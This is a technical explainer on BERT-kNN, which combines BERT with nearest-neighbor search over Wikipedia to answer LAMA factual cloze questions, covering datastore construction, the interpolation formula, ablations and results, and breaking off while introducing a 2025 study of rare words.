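# BERT-kNN: adding nearest-neighbor search to a pretrained language model

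## What BERT could recall, and why a search was added

BERT-kNN answers fill-in-the-blank questions about facts by combining BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with a search for similar sentences in Wikipedia. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze of LMU Munich presented it in *BERT-kNN* (2020), a short paper in the Findings volume of the conference EMNLP. On LAMA, a widely used set of factual questions, BERT-kNN scored 39.4 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for BERT alone, and it required no further training of BERT.

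### Learning by filling in blanks

A language model assigns probabilities to words in a text. Many learn by predicting each word from the words before it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) instead hid words in a passage and trained their model, BERT, to predict them from the text on both sides. They took the idea from the Cloze task, a fill-in-the-blank exercise from 1953.

The procedure works on tokens, the entries in the model's fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. Devlin and colleagues picked 15 percent of the tokens in each passage at random. They replaced 80 percent of these with the placeholder [MASK], swapped 10 percent for a random token and left 10 percent unchanged. They didn't mask all of them because the placeholder would be absent from most texts the model would later process. For every position, the model computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents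 the token in its context. It then uses the embedding at the blank to compute a probability for each entry in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the hidden word more probable. BERT-base has 110 million weights and BERT-large has 340 million.

BERT was trained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, excluding Wikipedia's lists and tables. The text didn't mark which sentences state facts, but filling the blank in "Dante was born in [MASK]" requires a fact, so training to fill such blanks could store facts in the model's weights. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can produce from its weights, without looking anything up.

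The same format can be used to test how much BERT can recall. "Who wrote 'Ulysses'?" becomes the cloze question "[MASK] wrote 'Ulysses'", a statement with a blank, and the word with the highest probability counts as the answer. Kassner (2025) points out in the dissertation *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models*, which includes BERT-kNN as a chapter, that cloze questions match the input BERT was trained on. BERT can therefore answer them without extra training on questions and answers, which might teach it new facts.

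### LAMA, a test made of blanks

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a test called LAMA, for "language model analysis". The test counts a model as knowing a fact if it fills in the blank correctly. Most of the questions start as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For each encyclopedic relation, the researchers wrote one template, such as "X was born in Y", then replaced X with the subject and left Y blank. The questions come from four sources, and BERT scored as follows on each.

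| Source | Content | Relations | Questions | BERT-base (P@1, %) | BERT-large (P@1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleRE | Birthplaces, birth dates and places of death, extracted by hand from Wikipedia | 3 | 5,527 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | Facts from the public database Wikidata, such as official languages and manufacturers | 41 | 34,039 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | Common sense, such as "Ravens can fly" | 16 | 11,458 | 15.6 | 19.2 |
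| SQuAD | Reading-comprehension questions, rewritten by hand as statements | none | 305 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

Every correct answer in LAMA is a single token. Longer answers would require a procedure for choosing several tokens in sequence, and its settings, such as how many candidates to keep and how to treat length, would make it less clear what the test measures. The single-token rule excludes birthplaces like New York, and Petroni and colleagues dropped two of GoogleRE's five relations because most of their answers were too long. Kalo and Fichtel later lifted the restriction in *KAMEL*, one of LAMA's many successors. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods and datasets for probing the factual knowledge in language models.

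The scores are P@1, or "precision at one". A question scores 1 if the model's top-ranked word is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. These scores are averaged within each relation and then across relations, so a relation with a few hundred questions counts as much as one with nearly a thousand.

This measure is strict, and sometimes unfair on common-sense questions. For "Birds have [MASK]", BERT-large ranked "wings" first, then "nests", then "feathers". The answer in LAMA is "feathers", so "wings" counted as wrong. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) makes the same objection with "legs" and "eyes", which would be just as true. LAMA discards other correct answers before ranking, but only those recorded in its data. The problem hardly affects GoogleRE, since a person has one birthplace.

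Petroni and colleagues compared BERT-large with a program that extracts facts from sentences. They gave the program the sentences that state the facts and matched names generously in its favor. It scored 7.6 on GoogleRE, lower than BERT, and 33.8 on T-REx, slightly higher than BERT. They suggested that language models might one day become a viable alternative to databases of facts extracted from text.

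Other figures in the same study make the result look less like evidence of memory. A method that ignores the subject and always ranks answers by how common they are within the relation scores 22.0 on T-REx, two thirds of BERT-large's score. BERT-large also did better when the answer appeared often in its training text, but not when the subject did. If it were recalling facts about Dante, one would expect more text about Dante to help. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together rather than what the sentences mean.

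### Guessing from the sound of a name

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) pursued that doubt in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*. They describe a friend at a quiz who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but answers Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname. The friend has scored 50 percent but may know nothing about either man.

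BERT-base seems to guess a person's native language from their name. It answered French for Marais, Italian for Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis and Kurdish for Kad Merad. All four are French actors, but BERT-base was right only about Marais, whose name sounds French.

To see how far such guessing carried BERT's scores, Poerner and colleagues removed the easily guessed questions from GoogleRE and T-REx. They called what remained LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names", and used two filters to produce it:

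- The string match filter deletes a question if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Apple Watch" and "Apple". It removes 81 percent of the questions about manufacturers, among them one asking who produces the Fiat Multipla.
- The person name filter covers birthplace, place of death, nationality and language. It splits a name into its parts and puts each part to BERT in a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: [MASK]". If the correct answer is among BERT's top three words for any part, the filter deletes the question. For places, the sentence asks for a city or country instead.

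BERT's mean P@1 fell by 5 to 10 points. The damage was very uneven, as the breakdown in a later version of the paper makes clear. These are the scores of BERT-base before and after both filters:

| Relation | LAMA (P@1, %) | LAMA-UHN (P@1, %) | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (T-REx) | 85.6 | 31.4 | 191 of 982 |
| Named after (T-REx) | 61.6 | 5.0 | 160 of 645 |
| Native language (T-REx) | 72.2 | 45.8 | 415 of 977 |
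| Place of birth (GoogleRE) | 14.9 | 5.9 | 2,451 of 2,937 |

The drop shows that many of BERT's correct answers are not evidence of factual knowledge, since a guess from the name would have produced them too. Not every lost point was necessarily a guess, because the filters delete a question when the name suggests the answer, whether or not BERT relied on the name. BERT's weights may well store some of the deleted facts.

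A model can still guess some answers in LAMA-UHN. It can do well on questions about people's native languages by favoring common languages, which neither filter prevents. The filters are also based on names and answers, not on how often a fact appears in print, so a fact that is hard to guess from a name isn't necessarily rare. This distinction matters because Kassner and Schütze claim an advantage on rare facts.

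### Keeping the text: kNN-LM

If BERT's weights hold fewer facts than its scores suggest, limited capacity may be one reason. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) thought it unlikely that a fixed number of weights could reliably store the millions of facts in Wikipedia. The alternative is to keep the text and search it for each question.

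Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) had already added nearest-neighbor search to ordinary next-word prediction in *Generalization through Memorization*. Their system, kNN-LM, rests on a hunch that recognizing similar contexts is easier than predicting the next word. For example, any English speaker can tell that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" call for the same continuation, even without knowing any of his titles. If the hunch is right, a model that predicts poorly could still be good at finding a similar passage, and the word that followed in that passage can serve as the prediction.

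To build the system, Khandelwal and colleagues ran a trained model once over its training text. At each position they stored a pair: the embedding of the preceding context, and the word that came next. The resulting collection is the datastore. When the model has to predict a word in a new text, three things happen:

1. The model computes the embedding of the new context, and a search finds the k stored embeddings closest to it (the "k nearest neighbors" of the name; here k was 1,024).
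2. Each neighbor votes for the word stored with it. A neighbor at distance d has a vote proportional to exp(−d), so close matches count for far more than distant ones. Votes for the same word add up, and a word that no neighbor carries gets zero.
3. The system mixes the outcome with the model's own prediction: p(word) = λ · p_kNN(word) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(word). The interpolation weight λ sets how much the search counts.

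One example concerns a singer who appeared in 1909 "as Micaela in Bizet's", where the next word is "Carmen". The model alone gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167. The search gave it 0.624, with the largest contribution coming from a stored sentence about Mahler bringing new operas to a theater. When the search's weight, λ, is 0.25, the best value on the main benchmark, the combined probability is about 0.28.

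The search lowered overall perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 on WikiText-103, a benchmark of about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia. Perplexity is the standard score for next-word prediction, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the words that actually occur. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. The search helped even though the datastore held only text the model had already trained on.

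In a larger experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues compared searching a text with training on it. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia reached a perplexity of 19.59, and one trained on all 3 billion tokens reached 15.17. They then gave the first model a datastore of the 3 billion tokens, and without further training it reached 13.73, a better score than that of the model trained on all 3 billion.

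Limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation, at least for this kind of model. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a version without dropout, which limits memorization by randomly disabling parts of a network during training. This version memorized the training text completely but did worse on new text, with a perplexity of 28.59 against 17.96 for the normal model. Mixing its predictions into those of the normal model improved perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the search. Memorizing the text made the network worse at identifying similar contexts. The datastore avoids this problem because it doesn't change the weights.

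None of this tested factual knowledge. Perplexity averages over every word in a text, and most of those words are not the answer to a question. Khandelwal and colleagues reported that the search helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts, but they based this on reading cases where it had clearly outperformed the model, rather than scoring it on a set of factual questions.

The GoogleRE facts in LAMA come from Wikipedia, which supplied most of BERT's training text, but BERT-base named the right birthplace only about 15 percent of the time. That fell to 6 percent when people whose names hinted at the answer were excluded. Kassner and Schütze considered this poor for a model that had processed more text than a person reads in a lifetime. They asked whether the kNN-LM idea would carry over to BERT, so that a search through the same text could recover facts that BERT had been trained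 on but could not produce from its weights.

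## How BERT-kNN answers a question

BERT-kNN adapts kNN-LM in three ways. It fills in blanks in factual statements instead of predicting the next word of a text. It runs a keyword search first, so the neighbor search covers only a few Wikipedia articles. It compares contexts by the embedding of a masked word, which reflects the text on both sides of the blank, while kNN-LM uses only the text before the word it predicts.

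Kassner and Schütze built the datastore once. For each question, BERT-kNN then filters the articles, runs a kNN search and interpolates the result with BERT's own prediction.

### The datastore

Kassner and Schütze started with a copy of English Wikipedia dated December 21, 2016. They masked each word of a sentence in turn, ran BERT-base on the result, and stored the embedding at the masked position together with the hidden word. For "Einstein was born in Ulm", they paired "Ulm" with the embedding from "Einstein was born in [MASK]", and "born" with the embedding from "Einstein was [MASK] in Ulm". The stored embeddings come from layer 11 of BERT-base's 12 layers, each of which recomputes every token's embedding from the previous layer's output.

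Masking makes the stored contexts comparable with the questions, because a question's embedding at [MASK] reflects only the surrounding words. If the stored word were left visible, its embedding would also reflect the word itself. Masking requires a separate run of BERT for every word, while kNN-LM needs only one pass over a text because it computes each embedding from the preceding words alone.

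Only words that are a single token in BERT's vocabulary get a pair, which is enough to cover LAMA's answers. The datastore has 900 million pairs, while Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. The single-token rule explains at least some of the difference.

Building the datastore took a lot of computing. Kassner and Schütze report that one graphics processor (GPU) embedded 300 contexts a second, and their server had eight:

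900,000,000 ÷ (300 × 8) = 375,000 seconds, or about 4.3 days.

Storage is the bigger problem. Each BERT-base embedding is a list of 768 numbers. At the usual four bytes per number, each pair takes 3,072 bytes and the full set takes about 2.8 terabytes, more than twenty times the server's 128 gigabytes of memory. Later systems of this kind have the same problem. *MLP Memory* (2025) reports a datastore of nearly 500 gigabytes for WikiText-103, a far smaller text, even with a small model, and proposes replacing the datastore with a network trained to imitate the search.

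### The article filter

For each question, a keyword search selects the part of the datastore to search for nearest neighbors. Kassner and Schütze took this keyword search from DrQA, a question-answering system that Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) presented in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*. DrQA first selects articles and then uses a trained network to extract an answer from them. BERT-kNN uses only the article search, which involves no machine learning.

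The search ranks articles by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). This gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in an article, and less weight the more articles it occurs in. A rare surname therefore gets a high weight, and "the" gets almost none. Chen and colleagues also counted bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) to capture some of the word order. To save memory, they assigned the bigrams to about 16.8 million numbered bins instead of listing each one.

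What BERT-kNN looks up depends on the question:

- If the dataset specifies the subject, as with "Hans Gefors" in "Hans Gefors was born in [MASK]", the search uses only the subject.
- If the subject has its own Wikipedia page, BERT-kNN skips the ranking and uses that page.
- For other questions, such as those from SQuAD, the search uses the whole statement without [MASK].

When articles need ranking, BERT-kNN keeps the top three. The first two rules give it some help, because LAMA's data marks the subject of each statement. A system that received the same statement from a user would have to identify the subject itself.

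The filter greatly reduces the number of pairs to search. Chen and colleagues counted 5,075,182 articles in the Wikipedia copy of the same date, so the datastore holds about 177 pairs per article on average. Three average articles contain about 530 pairs, whose embeddings take up less than two megabytes, so the neighbor search can easily compare the question with every pair.

The filter can also miss the right article. Chen and colleagues found the answer somewhere in the top five articles for 70 to 86 percent of questions, depending on the question set. Those figures are only a rough guide to BERT-kNN, which keeps fewer articles but often has the subject's own page. They also overstate how often the search found an article stating the fact, since an answer can appear in an article that doesn't state it. If the answer appears in none of the articles BERT-kNN selects, the search gives it a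 probability of zero, and only BERT can still supply it.

### The kNN search

BERT now processes the question itself, and the search uses the layer-11 embedding at [MASK]. It finds the 128 pairs in the selected articles whose embeddings are closest to it by Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to 768 dimensions. The neighbors vote as in kNN-LM, except that BERT-kNN first divides each distance by 6:

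p_kNN(w) ∝ Σ exp(−d / 6), summed over the neighbors that carry the word w.

Here d is a neighbor's distance from the question, and ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each word's total by the sum of all votes turns the totals into probabilities.

Suppose the question is "Albert Einstein was born in [MASK]" and the search returns only four neighbors. The contexts and distances below are invented.

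| Stored context | Word | Distance | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein was born in [MASK] | Ulm | 6 | 0.368 |
| The family moved to [MASK] | Munich | 12 | 0.135 |
| He went to school in [MASK] | Munich | 12 | 0.135 |
| He later left [MASK] | Germany | 18 | 0.050 |

The votes add up to 0.688, so "Ulm" gets a probability of 0.53, "Munich" 0.39 and "Germany" 0.07. A third "Munich" at distance 12 would raise the total for "Munich" to 0.406, ahead of "Ulm". So a word that appears in several loosely similar sentences of an article can beat a word from the one sentence that states the fact.

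The 6 in the formula controls how strongly closeness counts. With it, a neighbor has about 2.7 times the vote of one 6 units farther away. Without it, the factor would be about 400, and "Ulm" would receive more than 99 percent of the vote. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) studied the same setting in kNN-LM under the name "temperature". The original kNN-LM happened to work well without scaling, but in some variants the best temperature improved perplexity by up to 3.7 percent over the default.

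The probabilities depend only on the differences between the neighbors' distances. If all four neighbors were 30 units farther away, every vote would shrink by the same factor and the probabilities would not change. The search can therefore put nearly all its probability on one word even when none of the neighbors resembles the question.

This kind of search commonly concentrates probability on a few words. *Memory Decoder* (2025) reports that neighbor searches for next-word prediction typically give a nonzero probability to only two or three words out of a vocabulary of 50,257. It attributes this partly to the limit of k neighbors and partly to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where the closest neighbors get most of the weight.

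An article has 177 pairs on average, so a search for 128 neighbors within a single page of average length returns most of the page's pairs. The answer then depends more on the votes than on which pairs the search selects.

### The interpolation

The last step is the same as in kNN-LM, with an interpolation weight λ of 0.3:

p(w) = 0.3 · p_kNN(w) + 0.7 · p_BERT(w)

One of Kassner and Schütze's examples is "Hans Gefors was born in [MASK]", about a Swedish composer born in Stockholm. BERT's top three predictions were Oslo, Copenhagen and Bergen, which are all Scandinavian cities but wrong. The search gave Stockholm a probability of 1.0.

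| Word | BERT | Search | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | about 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Oslo | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.7 × 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Copenhagen | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.7 × 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Bergen | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.7 × 0.09 | 0.06 |

The printed example lists only the top three words from each source, which leaves out BERT's probability for Stockholm. The 0.09 is calculated backward from the printed result of 0.36. BERT apparently gave Stockholm about the same probability as Bergen. Kassner and Schütze emphasize this pattern, in which BERT predicts the right kind of answer and the search identifies the correct one.

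A weight of 0.3 may sound as if BERT usually prevails, but the arithmetic often favors the search. Call the search's top word A and BERT's top word B, and suppose the search is certain of A. Then A ends up with 0.3 + 0.7 · p_BERT(A), and B with 0.7 · p_BERT(B). A wins if

p_BERT(B) − p_BERT(A) < 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43.

BERT's top word must therefore lead the search's answer by more than 43 percentage points to remain the final answer. Oslo led Stockholm by about 13 points. BERT gave no word a probability above 0.28 in any of the four printed examples, so a fully certain search would have determined the answer in all four.

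When the search is less certain, the comparison is between two leads: A wins if 0.3 times its lead in the search exceeds 0.7 times B's lead in BERT. That exposes an error in another printed example, "ears can [MASK] sound", for which LAMA's answer is "hear". BERT gave "hear" 0.28 and "detect" 0.06, while the search gave "detect" 0.77 and "hear" 0.14. The formula yields:

- detect: 0.3 × 0.77 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.27
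- hear: 0.3 × 0.14 + 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.24

The table gives the reverse order, with "hear" at 0.27 and "detect" at 0.23. Rounding of the inputs can't explain the reversal. With the printed inputs, BERT-kNN would have answered "detect", which LAMA counts as wrong, while BERT alone was right. The row appears unchanged in Kassner's dissertation.

In the other two examples, the search strongly favored a reasonable answer that wasn't LAMA's. For the field in which the astronomer and mathematician Regiomontanus worked, the search gave "astronomy" 0.63 and "mathematics" 0.36. BERT-kNN answered "astronomy", but LAMA's answer is "mathematics". For "Tesla was in favour of the [MASK] current type", BERT-kNN answered "alternating", but LAMA's answer is "ac". In this row, the formula gives "electric" 0.20, not the printed 0.18, though the order stays the same. Four examples are too few to show how often the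 search misses LAMA's answer in this way.

The weight is also the same for every question. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) points out this weakness in a translation system with the same formula, where the model's share stays fixed however good or bad the retrieved matches are. In BERT-kNN, the search's probabilities don't reflect how close the neighbors were overall, so the interpolation can't give less weight to a poor set of neighbors.

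BERT-kNN took about two seconds to produce a complete answer on a server with 40 processor cores, though Kassner and Schütze note that faster code was possible. At that speed, the roughly 51,000 questions in LAMA would take about 28 hours.

### Which layer, and why the filter matters

Kassner and Schütze tested some of these choices by changing them and measuring P@1 on the combined GoogleRE and T-REx questions, where BERT-base alone scores 27.7.

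| Configuration | P@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Embeddings from layer 10 | 34.7 |
| Embeddings from layer 11 | 39.4 |
| Embeddings from layer 12 | 36.8 |
| Embeddings from layer 11, no article filter | 26.9 |

BERT makes its own prediction from layer 12, the last, but work on kNN-LM suggests why that layer might not be the best one for the search. Each layer has two main parts: self-attention, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. Khandelwal and colleagues got a lower (better) perplexity with embeddings taken just before the last feed-forward network (16.06) than with the model's final output (17.07). They suggested that the feed-forward network concentrates on predicting the word, while self-attention does more to represent the context. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap, 19.17 against 20.73, and argued that the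 search helps more when it uses a different representation of the text from the one behind the model's own prediction.

Layer 11 fits this account, since it also comes shortly before the final output. But layer 10 did worse than layer 12, so using earlier layers doesn't keep improving results. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) proposes choosing an embedding for kNN-LM by measuring how widely each candidate spreads texts apart and taking the one with the greater spread, which requires less computation than running the full search.

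The filter makes a much larger difference. Without it, the score drops by 12.5 points, to slightly below that of BERT alone, probably because the embedding at [MASK] captures the kind of word that belongs there better than it captures whom the sentence is about. In a search of all Wikipedia, "Hans Gefors was born in [MASK]" would then lie close to many sentences about other people's birthplaces. The filter supplies the missing identity. In an article about Gefors, even a sentence that begins with "He was born in" can provide the right city.

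However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, because Kassner and Schütze also made the search less exact when they removed it. To search all 900 million pairs, they used FAISS, a library for fast approximate search, instead of comparing full embeddings exactly. They compressed each embedding to 64 bytes, which reduced the whole collection to about 58 gigabytes. FAISS also grouped the embeddings into 40,960 clusters and searched only 64 of them (about 0.16 percent) per question, so it could not find the sentence with the answer if that sentence was in another cluster.

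Results from kNN-LM suggest that this roughness explains only a small part of the drop. Khandelwal and colleagues also searched compressed embeddings, and recomputing the distances at full precision improved perplexity only from 16.5 to 16.06. Xu and colleagues found that approximate search did slightly better than exact search. But both results measure perplexity, and a factual question may depend on a single stored sentence. Kassner and Schütze also don't report retuning k, λ or the distance scaling for the unfiltered search, and values that suit a few hundred pairs may not suit 900 million. An unfiltered search with exact distances, or a filtered one with compressed embeddings, would have separated the effects.

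### How the settings changed

The published settings differ considerably from those in a draft of May 2020, and from those of kNN-LM:

| Setting | kNN-LM on WikiText-103 | BERT-kNN, draft | BERT-kNN, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text searched | Whole datastore | 5 articles | 3 articles, or the subject's own page |
| Neighbors (k) | 1,024 | 512 | 128 |
| Weight of the search (λ) | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
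| P@1 on GoogleRE and T-REx (%) | – | 36.8 | 39.4 |

Lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.3 shifted the balance from the search to BERT. At 0.6, BERT could never have outweighed a search that gave one word a probability of 1, because BERT's top word would have needed a lead of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, over that word, and no probability exceeds 1. At 0.3, the search can never outweigh BERT when BERT gives one word a probability of 1. The score rose by 2.6 points between the versions, but so much changed at once that it is unclear which changes helped. The change in λ alone doesn't explain the different answers in the examples, because the search's probabilities changed too. For Regiomontanus, the draft's search had favored "mathematics", the answer listed in LAMA.

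For the published version, Kassner and Schütze tried all 840 combinations of one to five articles, seven values of λ, three values of k and eight distance scalings. These included the draft's values for the first three settings. They chose among the combinations using 610 questions, all 305 from SQuAD and 305 from ConceptNet. The search does poorly on ConceptNet's common-sense questions, which may have led to a lower λ.

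None of the 610 questions used to tune these four settings came from GoogleRE or T-REx, so the main score of 39.4 doesn't benefit from tuning on its own test questions. The SQuAD score does, because Kassner and Schütze removed the 305 ConceptNet questions from the test but kept the SQuAD ones. The choice of layer wasn't part of the grid, and the only comparison they report between layers 10, 11 and 12 uses the same GoogleRE and T-REx questions as the main score. If they chose layer 11 from that comparison, 39.4 is slightly inflated, though even the weakest of the three layers beat BERT alone by 7 points.

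## Results on guessable, hard-to-guess and new facts

On the combined GoogleRE and T-REx questions, BERT-kNN scored higher than BERT and three versions of BERT with added factual knowledge. Its lead over BERT grew on LAMA-UHN, which leaves out questions whose answers can be guessed from a name.

| Model | LAMA (P@1, %) | LAMA-UHN (P@1, %) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 27.7 | 20.6 | 7.1 |
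| BERT-large | 30.6 | 23.0 | 7.6 |
| ERNIE | 30.4 | 24.7 | 5.7 |
| KnowBert | 31.7 | 24.6 | 7.1 |
| E-BERT | 36.2 | 31.1 | 5.1 |
| BERT-kNN | 39.4 | 34.8 | 4.6 |

ERNIE, KnowBert and E-BERT receive an entity vector along with the question. This is a list of numbers that represents a person, place or thing. ERNIE and KnowBert add layers to BERT for these vectors and train it further. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) avoided that training in *E-BERT*, a later version of their paper on guessing from names. They fitted a linear map that converts vectors learned from Wikipedia's text and links into input BERT can process like one of its own words. None of the three models could look up text during the test, so any facts they supplied about Jean Marais had to be stored in the vector or the model's weights, while BERT-kNN could search the article about him.

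The comparison is slightly uneven, mostly to BERT-kNN's disadvantage. Poerner and colleagues had the models choose among about 21,000 words, or 18,000 for ERNIE and KnowBert. Kassner and Schütze used a somewhat larger vocabulary, which makes a wrong word more likely to rank first. They also used the version of BERT-base that ignores capital letters. BERT-base scored 29.2 in Poerner and colleagues' setup and 27.7 in Kassner and Schütze's, so about half of BERT-large's apparent lead over BERT-base in the table comes from the difference in setup. E-BERT was also at a disadvantage, because it had no vector for 6 percent of the questions and answered those as plain BERT.

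BERT-base loses a quarter of its score on LAMA-UHN, while BERT-kNN loses about 12 percent, so BERT-kNN's lead grows from 11.7 to 14.2 points. Some loss is unsurprising because BERT's predictions, including its guesses, still contribute 70 percent of BERT-kNN's final probability. A variant of E-BERT that receives only the entity's vector, not its name, loses just 0.9 points, but it starts from a much lower score of 29.1.

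### Where the mixture wins

Kassner and Schütze also scored BERT and the search separately on each dataset.

| Dataset | BERT-base (P@1, %) | Search alone (P@1, %) | BERT-kNN (P@1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleRE | 9.8 | 51.1 | 48.6 |
| T-REx | 29.1 | 34.4 | 38.7 |
| ConceptNet | 15.6 | 4.7 | 11.6 |
| SQuAD | 14.1 | 25.5 | 24.9 |

Combining BERT with the search works best on only one of these four datasets, T-REx, although the paper concludes that the combination "yields optimal results". The search alone does better on GoogleRE and SQuAD, and BERT alone does better on ConceptNet.

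T-REx affects the average score most because it contributes 41 of the 44 relations. It accounts for about 9 of the 11.7 points that BERT-kNN gains over BERT, even though the improvement on GoogleRE is four times as large as on T-REx. The May 2020 draft splits T-REx by relation type. On one-to-one relations, such as capitals, BERT scored 68.0, the search 72.7 and the mixture 78.0. On relations where many subjects share an answer, the search scored 29.8 and BERT 32.4, but the mixture still reached 37.4, so BERT and the search must often have been right on different questions.

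On GoogleRE, BERT answers fewer than one question in ten correctly, so it mostly contributes wrong answers. Some of them outweigh the search's answer when that answer is correct but has a low probability. The search's low weight of 0.3 probably makes this worse. In the draft, where the weight was 0.6, the mixture scored slightly higher than the search alone on birthplaces (46.4 against 45.5).

The SQuAD scores are not enough to tell whether mixing helps, because the 0.6-point gap amounts to about two of the 305 questions, and the same questions were also used to tune the settings. DrQA, the source of BERT-kNN's article search, scored 37.5 on these questions when Petroni and colleagues tested it.

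Kassner and Schütze suggest two reasons why the search doesn't help on ConceptNet. Wikipedia states common sense such as "birds can fly" less often than facts about people and places, and a keyword search is less likely to find the right article for such a statement. The way Petroni and colleagues assembled LAMA supports the first reason. They matched the facts in GoogleRE and T-REx to Wikipedia passages, and the SQuAD questions were written about Wikipedia text, but ConceptNet has no such link to Wikipedia. The search therefore helps only on the three datasets whose answers are in the text it searches, and these datasets favor any system that looks things up.

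The ConceptNet score also fell, from 13.8 in the draft to 11.6 in the later version, although BERT's weight had risen. One possible reason is that the search assigned higher probabilities to wrong answers. For "ears can [MASK] sound", its probability for "detect" rose from 0.23 to 0.77.

### The right kind of word and the right word

The draft has further examples of the pattern seen with Hans Gefors, where BERT predicted the right kind of answer but the search found the correct one. When asked where the singer Aglaja Orgeni died, BERT predicted Bucharest, Paris or Budapest, while the search correctly gave Vienna a probability of 1.0. For the headquarters of Interpol, BERT predicted Paris, London and Brussels, while the search correctly gave Lyon a probability of 0.86.

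These are selected examples, and Kassner and Schütze don't count how often the pattern holds, but results from Petroni and colleagues are consistent with it. On T-REx, BERT-large ranked the correct answer first about a third of the time, in the top ten about 60 percent and in the top hundred about 80 percent. They also noticed that its wrong answers were generally of the right type. A model like this needs only a modest increase in the right word's probability to rank it first, which the search can provide.

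The benefit of the search is clearest on questions about birth dates, because a person's name gives almost no clue to the year they were born, and no year is common enough to be a good guess. Neither of the LAMA-UHN filters removes any of these questions.

| Method | Birth dates in GoogleRE (P@1, %) |
|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 1.9 |
| Fact-extraction program, given the sentences that state the dates | 1.9 |
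| BERT-base | 1.5 |
| ERNIE | 1.9 |
| KnowBert | 2.4 |
| E-BERT | 1.9 |
| Search alone, draft version | 39.5 |
| BERT-kNN, draft version | 39.7 |

Entity vectors barely help with birth dates. A vector may place someone among Swedish composers, but it apparently doesn't preserve a year in a form that BERT can use. The search missed six in ten dates, although Wikipedia states all of them. Biographies contain many other years, some of which probably appear in contexts much like that of a birth date.

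Because LAMA accepts only one token as the answer to each question, some of the recorded errors are correct answers in another form, like "alternating" for "ac". This rule can also help BERT-kNN's score. In an example from the draft, BERT named "Constantinople" as the capital of the Ottoman Empire, which counted as wrong because the answer key has "Istanbul". The search shifted the mixture toward "Istanbul", so BERT-kNN was marked correct, though BERT's answer was just as good.

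### Hard to guess is not the same as rare

Kassner and Schütze cite BERT-kNN's larger lead on LAMA-UHN as evidence that it excels on rare facts. But the LAMA-UHN filters don't measure rarity, and Kassner and Schütze never count how often a fact appears in text. For example, Einstein's birth in Ulm is hard to guess but appears in many books, while the native language of an obscure Italian with an Italian name is easy to guess but appears in few texts.

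BERT is likely to struggle with rare facts. In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) tested how recall depends on repetition. They generated 800,000 artificial facts, divided them into 100 groups, and put the first group into the training text once, the second twice, and so on up to 100 times. They then trained a very small, single-layer BERT on this text and asked it to complete the same facts. It recalled almost none of the facts it had seen fewer than 15 times, and about 80 percent of those it had seen 100 times. The exact threshold is specific to that small model, which they had deliberately given more facts than it could hold. A datastore has no such threshold, because it keeps even a sentence that occurs only once.

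That makes an advantage on rare facts plausible, but showing it would require sorting the questions by rarity, as later studies do. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested ten models on 14,000 questions, using monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how often people write about it. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, GPT-3 answered 19 percent correctly, and a far smaller model with a retrieved paragraph in its input did better. On popular subjects, the retrieved text sometimes caused large models to make errors. For some relations, such as the country of a place, accuracy was high regardless of popularity, apparently because the models could guess the answers. *RPDR* (2026) also defines rare questions by how seldom their subject appears. Kassner and Schütze could have sorted LAMA this way, but they report no such breakdown.

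### Evidence against nearest-neighbor search on rare words

In a later study, *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested the common belief that a datastore helps most with rare things. They found that kNN-LM, the system BERT-kNN adapts, makes rare words less likely. They used GPT2-XL, a next-word predictor with 1.5 billion weights whose training text excluded Wikipedia, and gave it a datastore of 117 million tokens from WikiText-103. The standard test texts share much of their vocabulary with the training texts, so they split the collection again to put more rare words in the test portion.

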